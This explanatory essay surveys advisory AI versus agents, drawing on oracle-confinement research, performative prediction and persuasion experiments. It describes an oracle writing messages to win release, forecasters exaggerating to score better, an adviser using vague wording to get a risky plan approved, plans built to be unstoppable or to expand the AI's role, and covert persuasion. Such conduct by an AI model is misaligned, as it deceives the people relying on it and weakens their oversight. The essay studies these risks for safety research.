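# Advisory AI and the pressure to let it act: can an AI be kept to giving advice?

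## What an advisory AI is and how it differs from an agent

An advisory AI is a system whose only output is information or advice for people. It may answer a question, forecast a price or draw up a plan, but a person has to act on what it produces. An agent takes actions to achieve a goal, without a person performing each one. Route planners, chess analysis programs and chatbots confined to a text window are advisory systems, while self-driving cars and automated trading programs are agents. Since at least the early 2010s, people who worry about the safety of very capable AI have argued over whether advisory AI could provide most of the benefits of machine intelligence with much less of the danger.

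### One request, three systems

Suppose a company spends $200,000 a month on electricity and asks an AI system to find one change that will lower the bill. The system reads the meter data and predicts the monthly saving from each possible change. Raising the server room temperature by two degrees would save $8,000. Moving heavy computing jobs to the night would save $11,000. Switching off the standby chiller, which runs all year in case the main one fails, would save $14,000, so the system ranks it first. The meter data contain nothing about the company's insurance contract, which requires the standby chiller to stay on.

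An advisory AI prints the list with its estimates. The facilities manager crosses out the chiller, moves the computing jobs, and gives up $3,000 a month in predicted savings to keep the insurance valid.

An agent that asks before acting sends a message proposing to switch off the chiller. It then waits at an approval step, where a person must accept an action before the system carries it out. The manager refuses if they remember the contract, but if they are busy and click yes, the system switches off the chiller.

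An agent that does not ask switches off the chiller straight away. The manager finds out from a log, or from the insurer.

All three systems ran the same calculation and made the same mistake. The adviser's mistake has no effect until someone does the work of carrying out its advice. With the agent that asks first, the mistake takes effect if someone simply agrees to the action. The agent that doesn't ask acts on the mistake right away, so someone has to notice it and undo it in time.

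Google has used two of these arrangements. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2016 to recommend more efficient ways of cooling data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. Computer Weekly reported a 40% drop in cooling energy at one live site during that stage. But the operators told the developers that implementing the advice took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 a successor system was adjusting the cooling directly.

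Every five minutes the successor takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the combination that uses least energy within a set of safety constraints. A local control system checks the resulting instructions against its own constraints and then implements them. Operators can leave AI control at any time, but they no longer carry out the changes themselves. Savings averaged around 30 percent, within operating limits that the developers had deliberately drawn narrow. (The 40% figure comes from a single site and the 30% figure from several, so the pair does not show whether acting directly saved more or less than advising.)

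### Karnofsky's two steps

The best-known statement of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for taking it for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent. The critique became the most upvoted article in the history of the forum LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. In it he described each kind of system as a program with two steps:

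- **Tool.** (1) Using an existing data set D, calculate which action A would give the highest value of some parameter P. (2) Report the calculation in a form that a person can follow, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well.
- **Agent.** (1) Make the same calculation. (2) Execute A.

In the energy example, P is the monthly saving, D is the meter data, and A is switching off the chiller. All the difficult work in both programs is in step 1, so on this account a tool can be as intelligent as an agent.

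Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't try to get the driver to take the route, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. Karnofsky called it "a category error" to describe a tool as wanting something. He granted that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but denied that any such function drives it.

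Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier email exchange between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, sketches the same design in a few lines of code. The code turns the user's request into a scoring function, loops over a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from fixed data, and keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. The last line reports that action. If a programmer changed the line to execute the action instead, the tool would become an agent. Karnofsky's case for tools concerned deception and runaway goals. He did not think tools were safe in every respect, and he told Tallinn that such a system would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

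According to Karnofsky, programmers can separate the two steps in "most/all modern software". Watson, a question-answering system, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it can just as well display its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring actions before executing any. If so, even a very general AI could stop before execution. He allowed for exceptions, such as a "black box" emulation of a human brain.

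One objection was that good scoring requires collecting data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data D as given. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can report that and suggest how to get it. People could later let it collect certain kinds of data without their review, once those kinds of collection had proved to work as intended.

The separability claim has two parts, which have not held up equally well. The first, that people can leave out the execution step, is still true of today's language models, which produce text. That text changes nothing outside the conversation until a person or a scaffold acts on it. A scaffold is ordinary software that feeds observations to a model and carries out what the model outputs.

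The other part is that people can inspect step 1 and see the options and their scores. Karnofsky himself lost confidence in this part. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) seem to make that kind of transparency extremely hard to achieve, and that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. A trained neural network may not contain a readable loop over actions, so the facilities manager might get a recommendation and a fluent explanation with no assurance that the explanation describes how the network produced the recommendation.

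### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a finer division, into four types of AI. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises three of them. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. The fourth type is the tool, which Bostrom defined as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". A reader quotes this definition in the discussion of the following week's notes, *Superintelligence 16*.

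If a company wanted to lower its electricity bill, an oracle would tell it which change would save the most. A genie would carry out a command to cut the bill by five percent and then stop. A sovereign would run the company's energy supply from then on.

Oracles are easily confused with tools, and the two sides of the 2012 debate disagreed about how they relate. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts what the system does but leaves open whether it has goals. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles pictured either a hostile agent trapped in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. His tool was supposed to have no motivation at all, so nothing in it would need to be confined. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute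 classed the tool as a kind of oracle in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he wrote of "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

Grace reports that Bostrom treated his types of AI as different approaches to control, with much the same ultimate capabilities, because an oracle can write out the steps a genie would have taken, and a genie given only questions works as an oracle. Genies and sovereigns differ especially little, since designers could make either one describe what it will do before doing it.

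Grace suggested that the four names reflect differences in goal-directedness and oversight. Goal-directedness is the extent to which the AI acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting directly to stimuli or following rules without regard to consequences. Oversight is the degree to which humans have a continuing say in what it does. A sovereign has strong goals and little oversight, a genie has strong goals and a good deal of oversight, and an ordinary tool has weak goals and much oversight. She called an AI with weak goals and little oversight an autonomous tool. Her example was an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging books about them, without trying to bring about any particular result.

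The fit is loose, as Grace herself said, because an oracle may be a kind of tool, or a tightly constrained agent that belongs with the genies. But the two axes show something the names hide, which is that goal-directedness and oversight are broadly substitutes. The less direction people give, the more the machine has to supply. The manager who uses the adviser has to read the list every month and choose. To stop doing that, the manager must either settle for a task so routine that its designer can fix everything in advance, or give the machine the goal to pursue.

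### Three pillars of agency

Oversight concerns what people do, so it does not measure what the system could do if nobody were watching. A more recent definition, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), is useful for that. It breaks agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

**Affordances** are the actions open to a system, such as sending text, running code or moving money. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, has none, so their thoughts cannot affect the world, however intelligent they are.

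**Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities does not, but it gains a preference if its programmers give one class double weight. A language model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed either. Developers typically change this by then training it to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters like. Even without that training, a software scaffold can put a goal into the model's input at every turn, so that the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

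**Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to use it, which includes learning, memory and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose the danger that most concerns them, an irreversible loss of human control. Removing any one should therefore prevent most forms of it. The table applies their definitions to the systems above. The ratings of Bostrom's types, Karnofsky's tool and Google's controller are rough and do not come from Bengio and colleagues.

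| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet | Displays results | None | Minimal |
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Reports only | None, by design | High |
| Oracle with goals | Answers only | Present | High |
| Chatbot in a text window | Text to its user | Some, from training | Broad |
| Google's cooling controller | Cooling equipment | Present, for one quantity | Narrow |
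| Genie, or agent that asks | Wide, after a command or approval | Present | High |
| Sovereign, or agent that does not ask | Wide | Present | High |

A system can thus be advisory because it lacks goals, or because it has goals but lacks the means to act on them. Karnofsky's tool is the first kind, and would still lack goals if somebody connected it to the chiller. An oracle with goals is the second kind. Present-day chatbots are closer to the oracle, since their training has already given them some goal-directedness and they stay advisory mostly because they are confined to a text window. Google's controller has both goals and affordances, but its knowledge covers little besides cooling. An agent that asks before acting has all three pillars, so its safety depends on the person who approves its actions.

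Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a predictor that has no goals and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and it can only output probabilities. By their argument, either restriction should be enough to prevent agency, but they impose both because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure may fall short.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design further. It moves whatever agency a task requires out of the model and into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", with the predictor serving as a check on it. This recovers part of what Karnofsky wanted, because the step that acts is separate from the step that calculates and is written in code that people can read.

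How much safety anyone can expect from advisory AI depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Can the people who run an advisory system keep it from acting?
2. Will competition push its owners to let it act?
3. If a system does act, but announces each action beforehand, does the announcement make it safe enough?

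## How an adviser changes the world through its answers

Suppose engineers confine an advisory AI perfectly, so that it has no network connection, runs no code, controls no money or machinery, and can only show text to a person. The system can still change the world through its reader, because people ask for advice that they intend to use.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the confinement holds and that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent. They also assume that at least one of the texts it could write would get it released, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then always write such a text. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* had already suggested how such a text might work, for instance through bribery, blackmail, a show of benevolence, or answers whose later effects lead to release. There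 is little evidence that people would fall for this. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing sessions in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often. They assume the worst mainly because a design that is safe against such an oracle should also be safe against weaker ones.

Advice can also do harm when the system giving it, unlike that oracle, doesn't choose its words for the reaction they will cause. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare some of its end-stage patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours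 respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model now separates long from short survivors even more sharply than before.

Anyone who checked only the model's accuracy would call this a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then it has changed nobody's outcome and so was useless for decisions. None of this depends on the model having goals. Karnofsky's tool could cause the same harm, because removing a system's goals removes only its intentional influence.

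### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes what it forecasts. The problem is much older than the term. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a debate that began in the 1920s over whether anyone can publicly predict social events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a simple case. A company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. Once a forecast is public, investors and customers respond to it, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast:

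profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast

If a forecaster works out that the company would earn 6 if left alone, and publishes that figure, the company then earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 7.8 instead raises the profit to 8.88. A forecast f is right only if f = 4.2 + 0.6f, which gives f = 10.5.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
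| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The forecast of 10.5 is self-fulfilling: it comes true because people read it and respond. It is 75% above what the company would have earned otherwise. A developer could reach it unintentionally by correcting the model after each result, since each correction closes 40% of the remaining gap. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle in general terms. Developers fit a model to the world, and deploying the model shifts the world away from the data they fitted.

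The shift also makes it harder to learn from experience. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less the model can learn from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users behave as the app predicts, which makes its model look accurate, while the wider population does the opposite.

For some questions, any forecast an adviser publishes will be wrong, because the outcome depends on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents many infections, and without it they always occur. The true chance is therefore zero if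 the forecast is above 50% and 100% otherwise.

### Why a reward for accuracy can favour a panic

Other questions have several answers that would each be correct once published. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank this month is 5% if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted forecaster publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If the forecaster publishes 99% instead, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%.

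To see which one a reward for accuracy favours, one needs the idea of a proper scoring rule. This is a way of grading forecasts under which forecasters get their best expected grade by reporting what they actually believe. The squared-error rule is a common example. It counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the gap between that number and the forecast. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

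(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p equals q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, so they get the best score by reporting q honestly. The bank's forecaster can change it, because the forecast affects q.

Both forecasts for the bank are correct, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the panic. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore publish 99%. The rule rewards predictability, not bank runs as such, and a bank that is almost sure to fail is easier to predict than one that is probably sound. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules (those under which only an honest report gets the best expected score) give better expected scores when the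 underlying probabilities are more extreme.

A forecast can get the best score without being accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run, which depends on how readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the true chance after readers reacted. Under the squared-error rule, the 10% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09. If the newspaper instead announces that a run is certain, the true chance is 94.6% under the paper's formula, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The AI therefore scores better by exaggerating, and the bank probably fails.

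Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the mismatch as small as one likes, but these rules attach very different stakes to different probabilities. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and proposed rules that use audits.

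All of this describes a forecaster that accounts for its own effect on the outcome. Whether a trained AI would do so depends partly on what its training rewarded. One way to check is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and arrows for what causes what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from such a graph which facts a system could have an incentive to control. Roughly, the decision must be able to affect the fact, and the fact must affect the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies a refined version of the test to a content recommender and finds that the recommender can have an incentive to change its users' opinions.

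Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew diagrams of question-answering systems in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct answers come from a source that the system's output can't affect, such as past records. The diagram then has no arrow from the answer to the outcome, so the system has no incentive to influence the outcome, and it keeps behaving that way after deployment even if its answers do affect outcomes there. The arrow appears if developers grade a stock forecaster on prices recorded after people have traded on its forecasts. The forecaster could then predict that a company will be worthless in a week and, if enough people trust it, bankrupt the company and receive a perfect score.

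Unlike the bank's forecaster, a model trained once on old data has never gained anything by causing a panic. But Hudson lists ways the incentive to influence outcomes could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, which will include some that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once it can tell that its forecasts have effects.

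### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. A user asks for some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. This erasure event, E, has a small probability, say 1 in 100.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does anyone read the answer.
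4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what F turns out to be, and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle can influence a reader only when the erasure doesn't happen, and its reward is then zero whatever it forecasts. Its best policy is to report what it expects F to be if nobody sees the forecast.

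This works well for the invented bank. When an answer is erased, the chance of a run is always 5%. The expected penalty is then 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and about 0.93 for a forecast of 99%. So the oracle reports 5%, and publishing that forecast keeps the depositors calm.

Learning only from erased answers works less well for the company. The oracle forecasts a profit of 6, and the company goes on to earn 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network, using only erased answers, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn from 0 to 25 if left alone. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because each published forecast raised the profit to 1.3 times the amount forecast.

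Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read the forecast knows they are not in a world where nobody reads it. The objection matters most when readers react strongly. If hardly anyone will respond to a forecast, the two worlds are nearly the same, and the counterfactual answer loses little accuracy.

The design has other drawbacks. Users lose the erased answers, and the oracle learns only from those. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it would take about 100,000 questions to get a thousand graded answers. Each question must also be precise enough for a machine to grade the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment whenever an answer is erased, so that the machine has a result to compare it with.

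The safety argument can also fail. It assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic grader, and that people who lose an answer won't take the obvious step of putting the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, its answer will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, and that forecast's influence on people will again affect the answer.

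A subtler failure came up in the discussion of *Contest* (2019), a forum post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that people would write a week later to their past selves if they had not seen its answer. If a hostile AI arose during that week and wrote the message itself, an honest oracle would pass the AI's text to its readers. Participants worked out that pausing all oracle use after an erasure, for the length of the forecast, would stop such messages from travelling back through a chain of oracles, though one could still come back a single step.

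### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second remedy lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The operators write a list of answers that they are satisfied would not lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". A choice from 32 answers carries five bits of information, and a choice from 1,024 carries ten.

This makes it possible to ask the oracle questions whose answers can't be checked against a known fact. For example, a foundation deciding which research project to fund can give the oracle a list, fund the project it picks and another drawn at random, and after a year reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

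The drawbacks are that the user must think of the possible answers beforehand and the oracle can't give its reasons. The facilities manager could ask which of three known changes saves the most, but couldn't ask for a new way to cool the servers or for an explanation of the ranking.

A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the bank's regulator offers two answers, 5% and 99%, and grades the oracle on accuracy, 99% still scores better. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design only for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They consider it worst suited to cases where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

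The operators must also reward each answer separately. An oracle that gains from a whole series of answers could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Several oracles working together could do the same. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits and need a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can grade the first half before asking for the second. If they can only grade the halves together, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

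Today's chatbots do not meet the conditions of either design. People read nearly everything the chatbots write, and the answers can run to hundreds of words in conversations with many turns. Armstrong conceded in *Contest* that his two designs rule out long discussions to clarify terms, which are a large part of what people use chatbots for.

### Conditional forecasts and ranges

Later researchers have looked for ways to keep more of the usefulness. One way is to forecast the result of each possible response separately. In the epidemic example, Boeken and colleagues let the forecaster say that infections will soar without distancing and stay low with it. Both statements remain true whatever the government decides after reading them, because the forecast affects infections only through that decision, and the forecaster has covered both choices.

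Most practical advice takes this form, including the list of savings for the facilities manager. But it brings back the incentive to influence the reader, because people see the outcome of only the option they choose. Hudson repeats an example from earlier work, adapted here to a manager choosing between two contractors. The manager wants the one more likely to finish on time. Contractor A has a 50% chance and contractor B a 25% chance, and the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the manager hires A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager hires B. The lie about A is never tested because A is not hired, and the honest forecast for B has a better expected score, −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

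Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the average of the others. Steering the manager towards a predictable contractor then doesn't improve a forecaster's score, because it makes prediction easier for its rivals by the same amount. A forecaster can also raise its score by correcting a rival's lie. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the manager makes the right choice. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. For the main proofs, Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters could all miss the same thing, and then none could correct the others.

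Heitzig suggests instead that the oracle report a set of values fixed by a rule laid down in advance, because picking one of several forecasts that would each come true is already a way of acting on the world. For simple questions, the set is a range from the value that would hold if the oracle gave no answer to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. The rule gives 6 to 10.5 for the company and just 5% for the bank, since the 5% forecast already confirms itself. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for the bank that gives a range from 5% to 99%, which would be of little use to a depositor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the choice for Scientist AI to people, through code outside the predictor that picks among self-consistent forecasts by criteria people can audit.

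### How far text moves its readers

How much these precautions matter depends on how strongly readers respond to what an AI writes. Two large experiments from 2026 measured that response for current models.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

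In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3%.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, which roughly tests the low-bandwidth idea, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. But it still persuaded people as well as those debaters did, and they moved opinion by 9.7 points. A limit of about fifty words is evidently much looser than one that allows only "yes" or "no".

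The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up. This suggests that people are bad at spotting false advice, at least on subjects they know only moderately well and cannot look up.

Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion but less so about advice, because a manager can approve a recommendation the same afternoon, before the effect fades.

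These participants had all agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other standard features, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had the ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

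Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the proposal, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was just detectable on the full opinion scale, but the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. But even among people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, and those who received it more often moved no further. Another reason is that the covert passages were short, with a median of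 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open condition, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about volume.

The covert version also had a drawback for whoever might deploy it, because its users were somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues note that they deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

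For an adviser, the difference between the two settings matters more than either number. A chatbot can try to change its users' minds about basic income only when the conversation gives it an opportunity. The facilities manager raises the subject of energy every month, asks for a recommendation and reads the arguments for it, which is much closer to the open conversation, where the effects were large. Remarks that an adviser slipped in on other matters would probably have little effect, but its main recommendation would get the reader's full attention even if it was wrong, whether by design or by mistake.

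Both experiments concerned opinions and small donations. Unlike the participants, the manager can compare last month's predicted saving with the actual bill, and knows things that the system doesn't, such as the terms of the insurance contract. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can also check for it by sending the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the replies. If an adviser can only produce text, such an audit can cover everything it does.

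## Whether good advice requires a system with goals

Two of the dangers described above come from a system that chooses its words for their effect. An oracle might write whatever gets it released, and a forecaster might announce a bank run because a panic is easy to predict. Karnofsky hoped to avoid both with a tool that has no aims. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a powerful adviser of that kind. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he argued that "just make suggestions" is a simple instruction in English, but a program has to pick its suggestion from an enormous number of candidates, so it needs a standard for what counts as better. He expected that standard to go wrong in many of the same ways in an adviser as in an agent.

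### Four unexplained parts

Karnofsky had sketched the tool in a few lines of code. Yudkowsky called four parts of that code "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work.

The code first turns the request into a scoring function, which requires working out what the user wants. A facilities manager who asks for a lower electricity bill also wants the servers to keep running and the insurance to stay valid, and may mention neither. The code then predicts the outcome of each action. This prediction needs a model of the world broad enough to cover anything a user might ask about.

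The sketch also loops over every possible action, which no real planner can do. A building with 40 machines that can each be on or off has about a trillion possible settings. Yudkowsky would have built Google Maps around a search method that finds a good route, though perhaps not the best one, without examining every route. For harder problems, finding such a method is most of the work. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube in seconds, but researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that outdid people at such problems would have to invent algorithms and write its own code. Its answers would then depend on which solutions its search could easily reach, as well as on the scoring function.

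The last part explains the plan to the user. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of continuations. Plans could score higher when the user understands them, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause other problems. If the score depends on whether the user ends up with true beliefs, the system can make a belief true by stating it. One reader's example was a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, hears that death is certain, and gives up. If the score instead depends on outcomes, the system can gain by telling the user something false that leads to a good result.

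Developers trained neural networks on text instead of filling in these four parts one at a time, and the networks came to do all four, though unevenly and without a readable scoring function. Yudkowsky's point still holds in a changed form. Nobody can look up the standard in the code any more, so one has to ask what standard the training applied.

### Two ways to score a plan

Karnofsky answered that a program which scores options and displays them wants nothing, so it has no motive to mislead anyone. Whether this is true depends on how the program scores a plan. It could score the plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, or by what would happen if the program proposed it. This difference came up in the discussion of *Tools versus agents*, a 2012 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, who later helped propose the counterfactual oracle.

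In the energy example, the adviser's wording could affect whether the manager switches off the standby chiller. Suppose the manager would probably refuse if the adviser recommended this plainly, but would probably agree to "optimise idle equipment", which means the same thing.

| Proposal | Monthly saving if carried out | Chance the manager agrees | Expected saving from proposing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
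| Switch off the standby chiller | $14,000 | 10% | $1,400 |
| Move computing jobs to the night | $11,000 | 80% | $8,800 |
| "Optimise idle equipment" | $14,000 | 90% | $12,600 |

A program that scores plans by how much they would save if carried out ranks the chiller first, and vague wording doesn't raise its score. The manager reads the plain description and crosses it out. A program that scores proposals by their expected effect, which depends on whether the manager approves them, ranks the vaguely worded version first. This requires no hidden desires, because the misleading description has the highest score.

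One commenter noted that scoring by effect also has an advantage, because it drops plans that people would refuse. If the designers allow only plain descriptions, the same program therefore ranks the computing jobs first, as the manager would have.

Karnofsky was therefore right about the program he sketched, which scores each action by the action's own outcome. Its weak point is how it describes its plans to people. Armstrong thought that the ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem, because something has to decide which parts of a huge calculation the manager sees. If the designers grade summaries by whether people later agree that they were good, the system is again choosing words for their effect. People also cannot pick the most faithful of several summaries unless they already know the plan. They can check summaries of plans small enough to understand in full, and hope that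 summaries of larger plans are as good.

### Plans that nobody stops, and plans that use the AI

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong also argued that a very capable planner that only gives advice would favour plans that people cannot stop, or do not want to stop until it is too late. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one after another. The same plan would fail if a tool proposed it, however well disguised, because people would become suspicious after the first deaths and could stop.

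The same preference can appear in a harmless setting. Suppose one change saves $14,000 a month, with an even chance that the manager cancels it after the first month. Over a year it saves on average 14,000 + 0.5 × 11 × 14,000 = $91,000. Another change saves $9,000 a month but comes with a twelve-month contract that nobody can cancel, so it saves $108,000. A planner that allows for cancellation recommends the contract, although the first change would save $168,000 if it ran all year. A good human consultant would also mention the risk of cancellation, but this planner treats the manager's freedom to change their mind only as a source of lost savings.

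In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong started from the fact that a good plan makes efficient use of the owner's resources, which include the AI itself. For almost any aim, then, a plan that has the AI carry out the work should score near the top, and the more capable the AI, the higher the plan should score. The plan could give the AI this role without stating it openly, for example by having people copy the AI's software into another design, or by arranging things so that they consult it constantly and always follow its advice. A reader objected that a tool asked for a plan would give one and stop, but the reply was that stopping afterwards doesn't limit what the plan contains.

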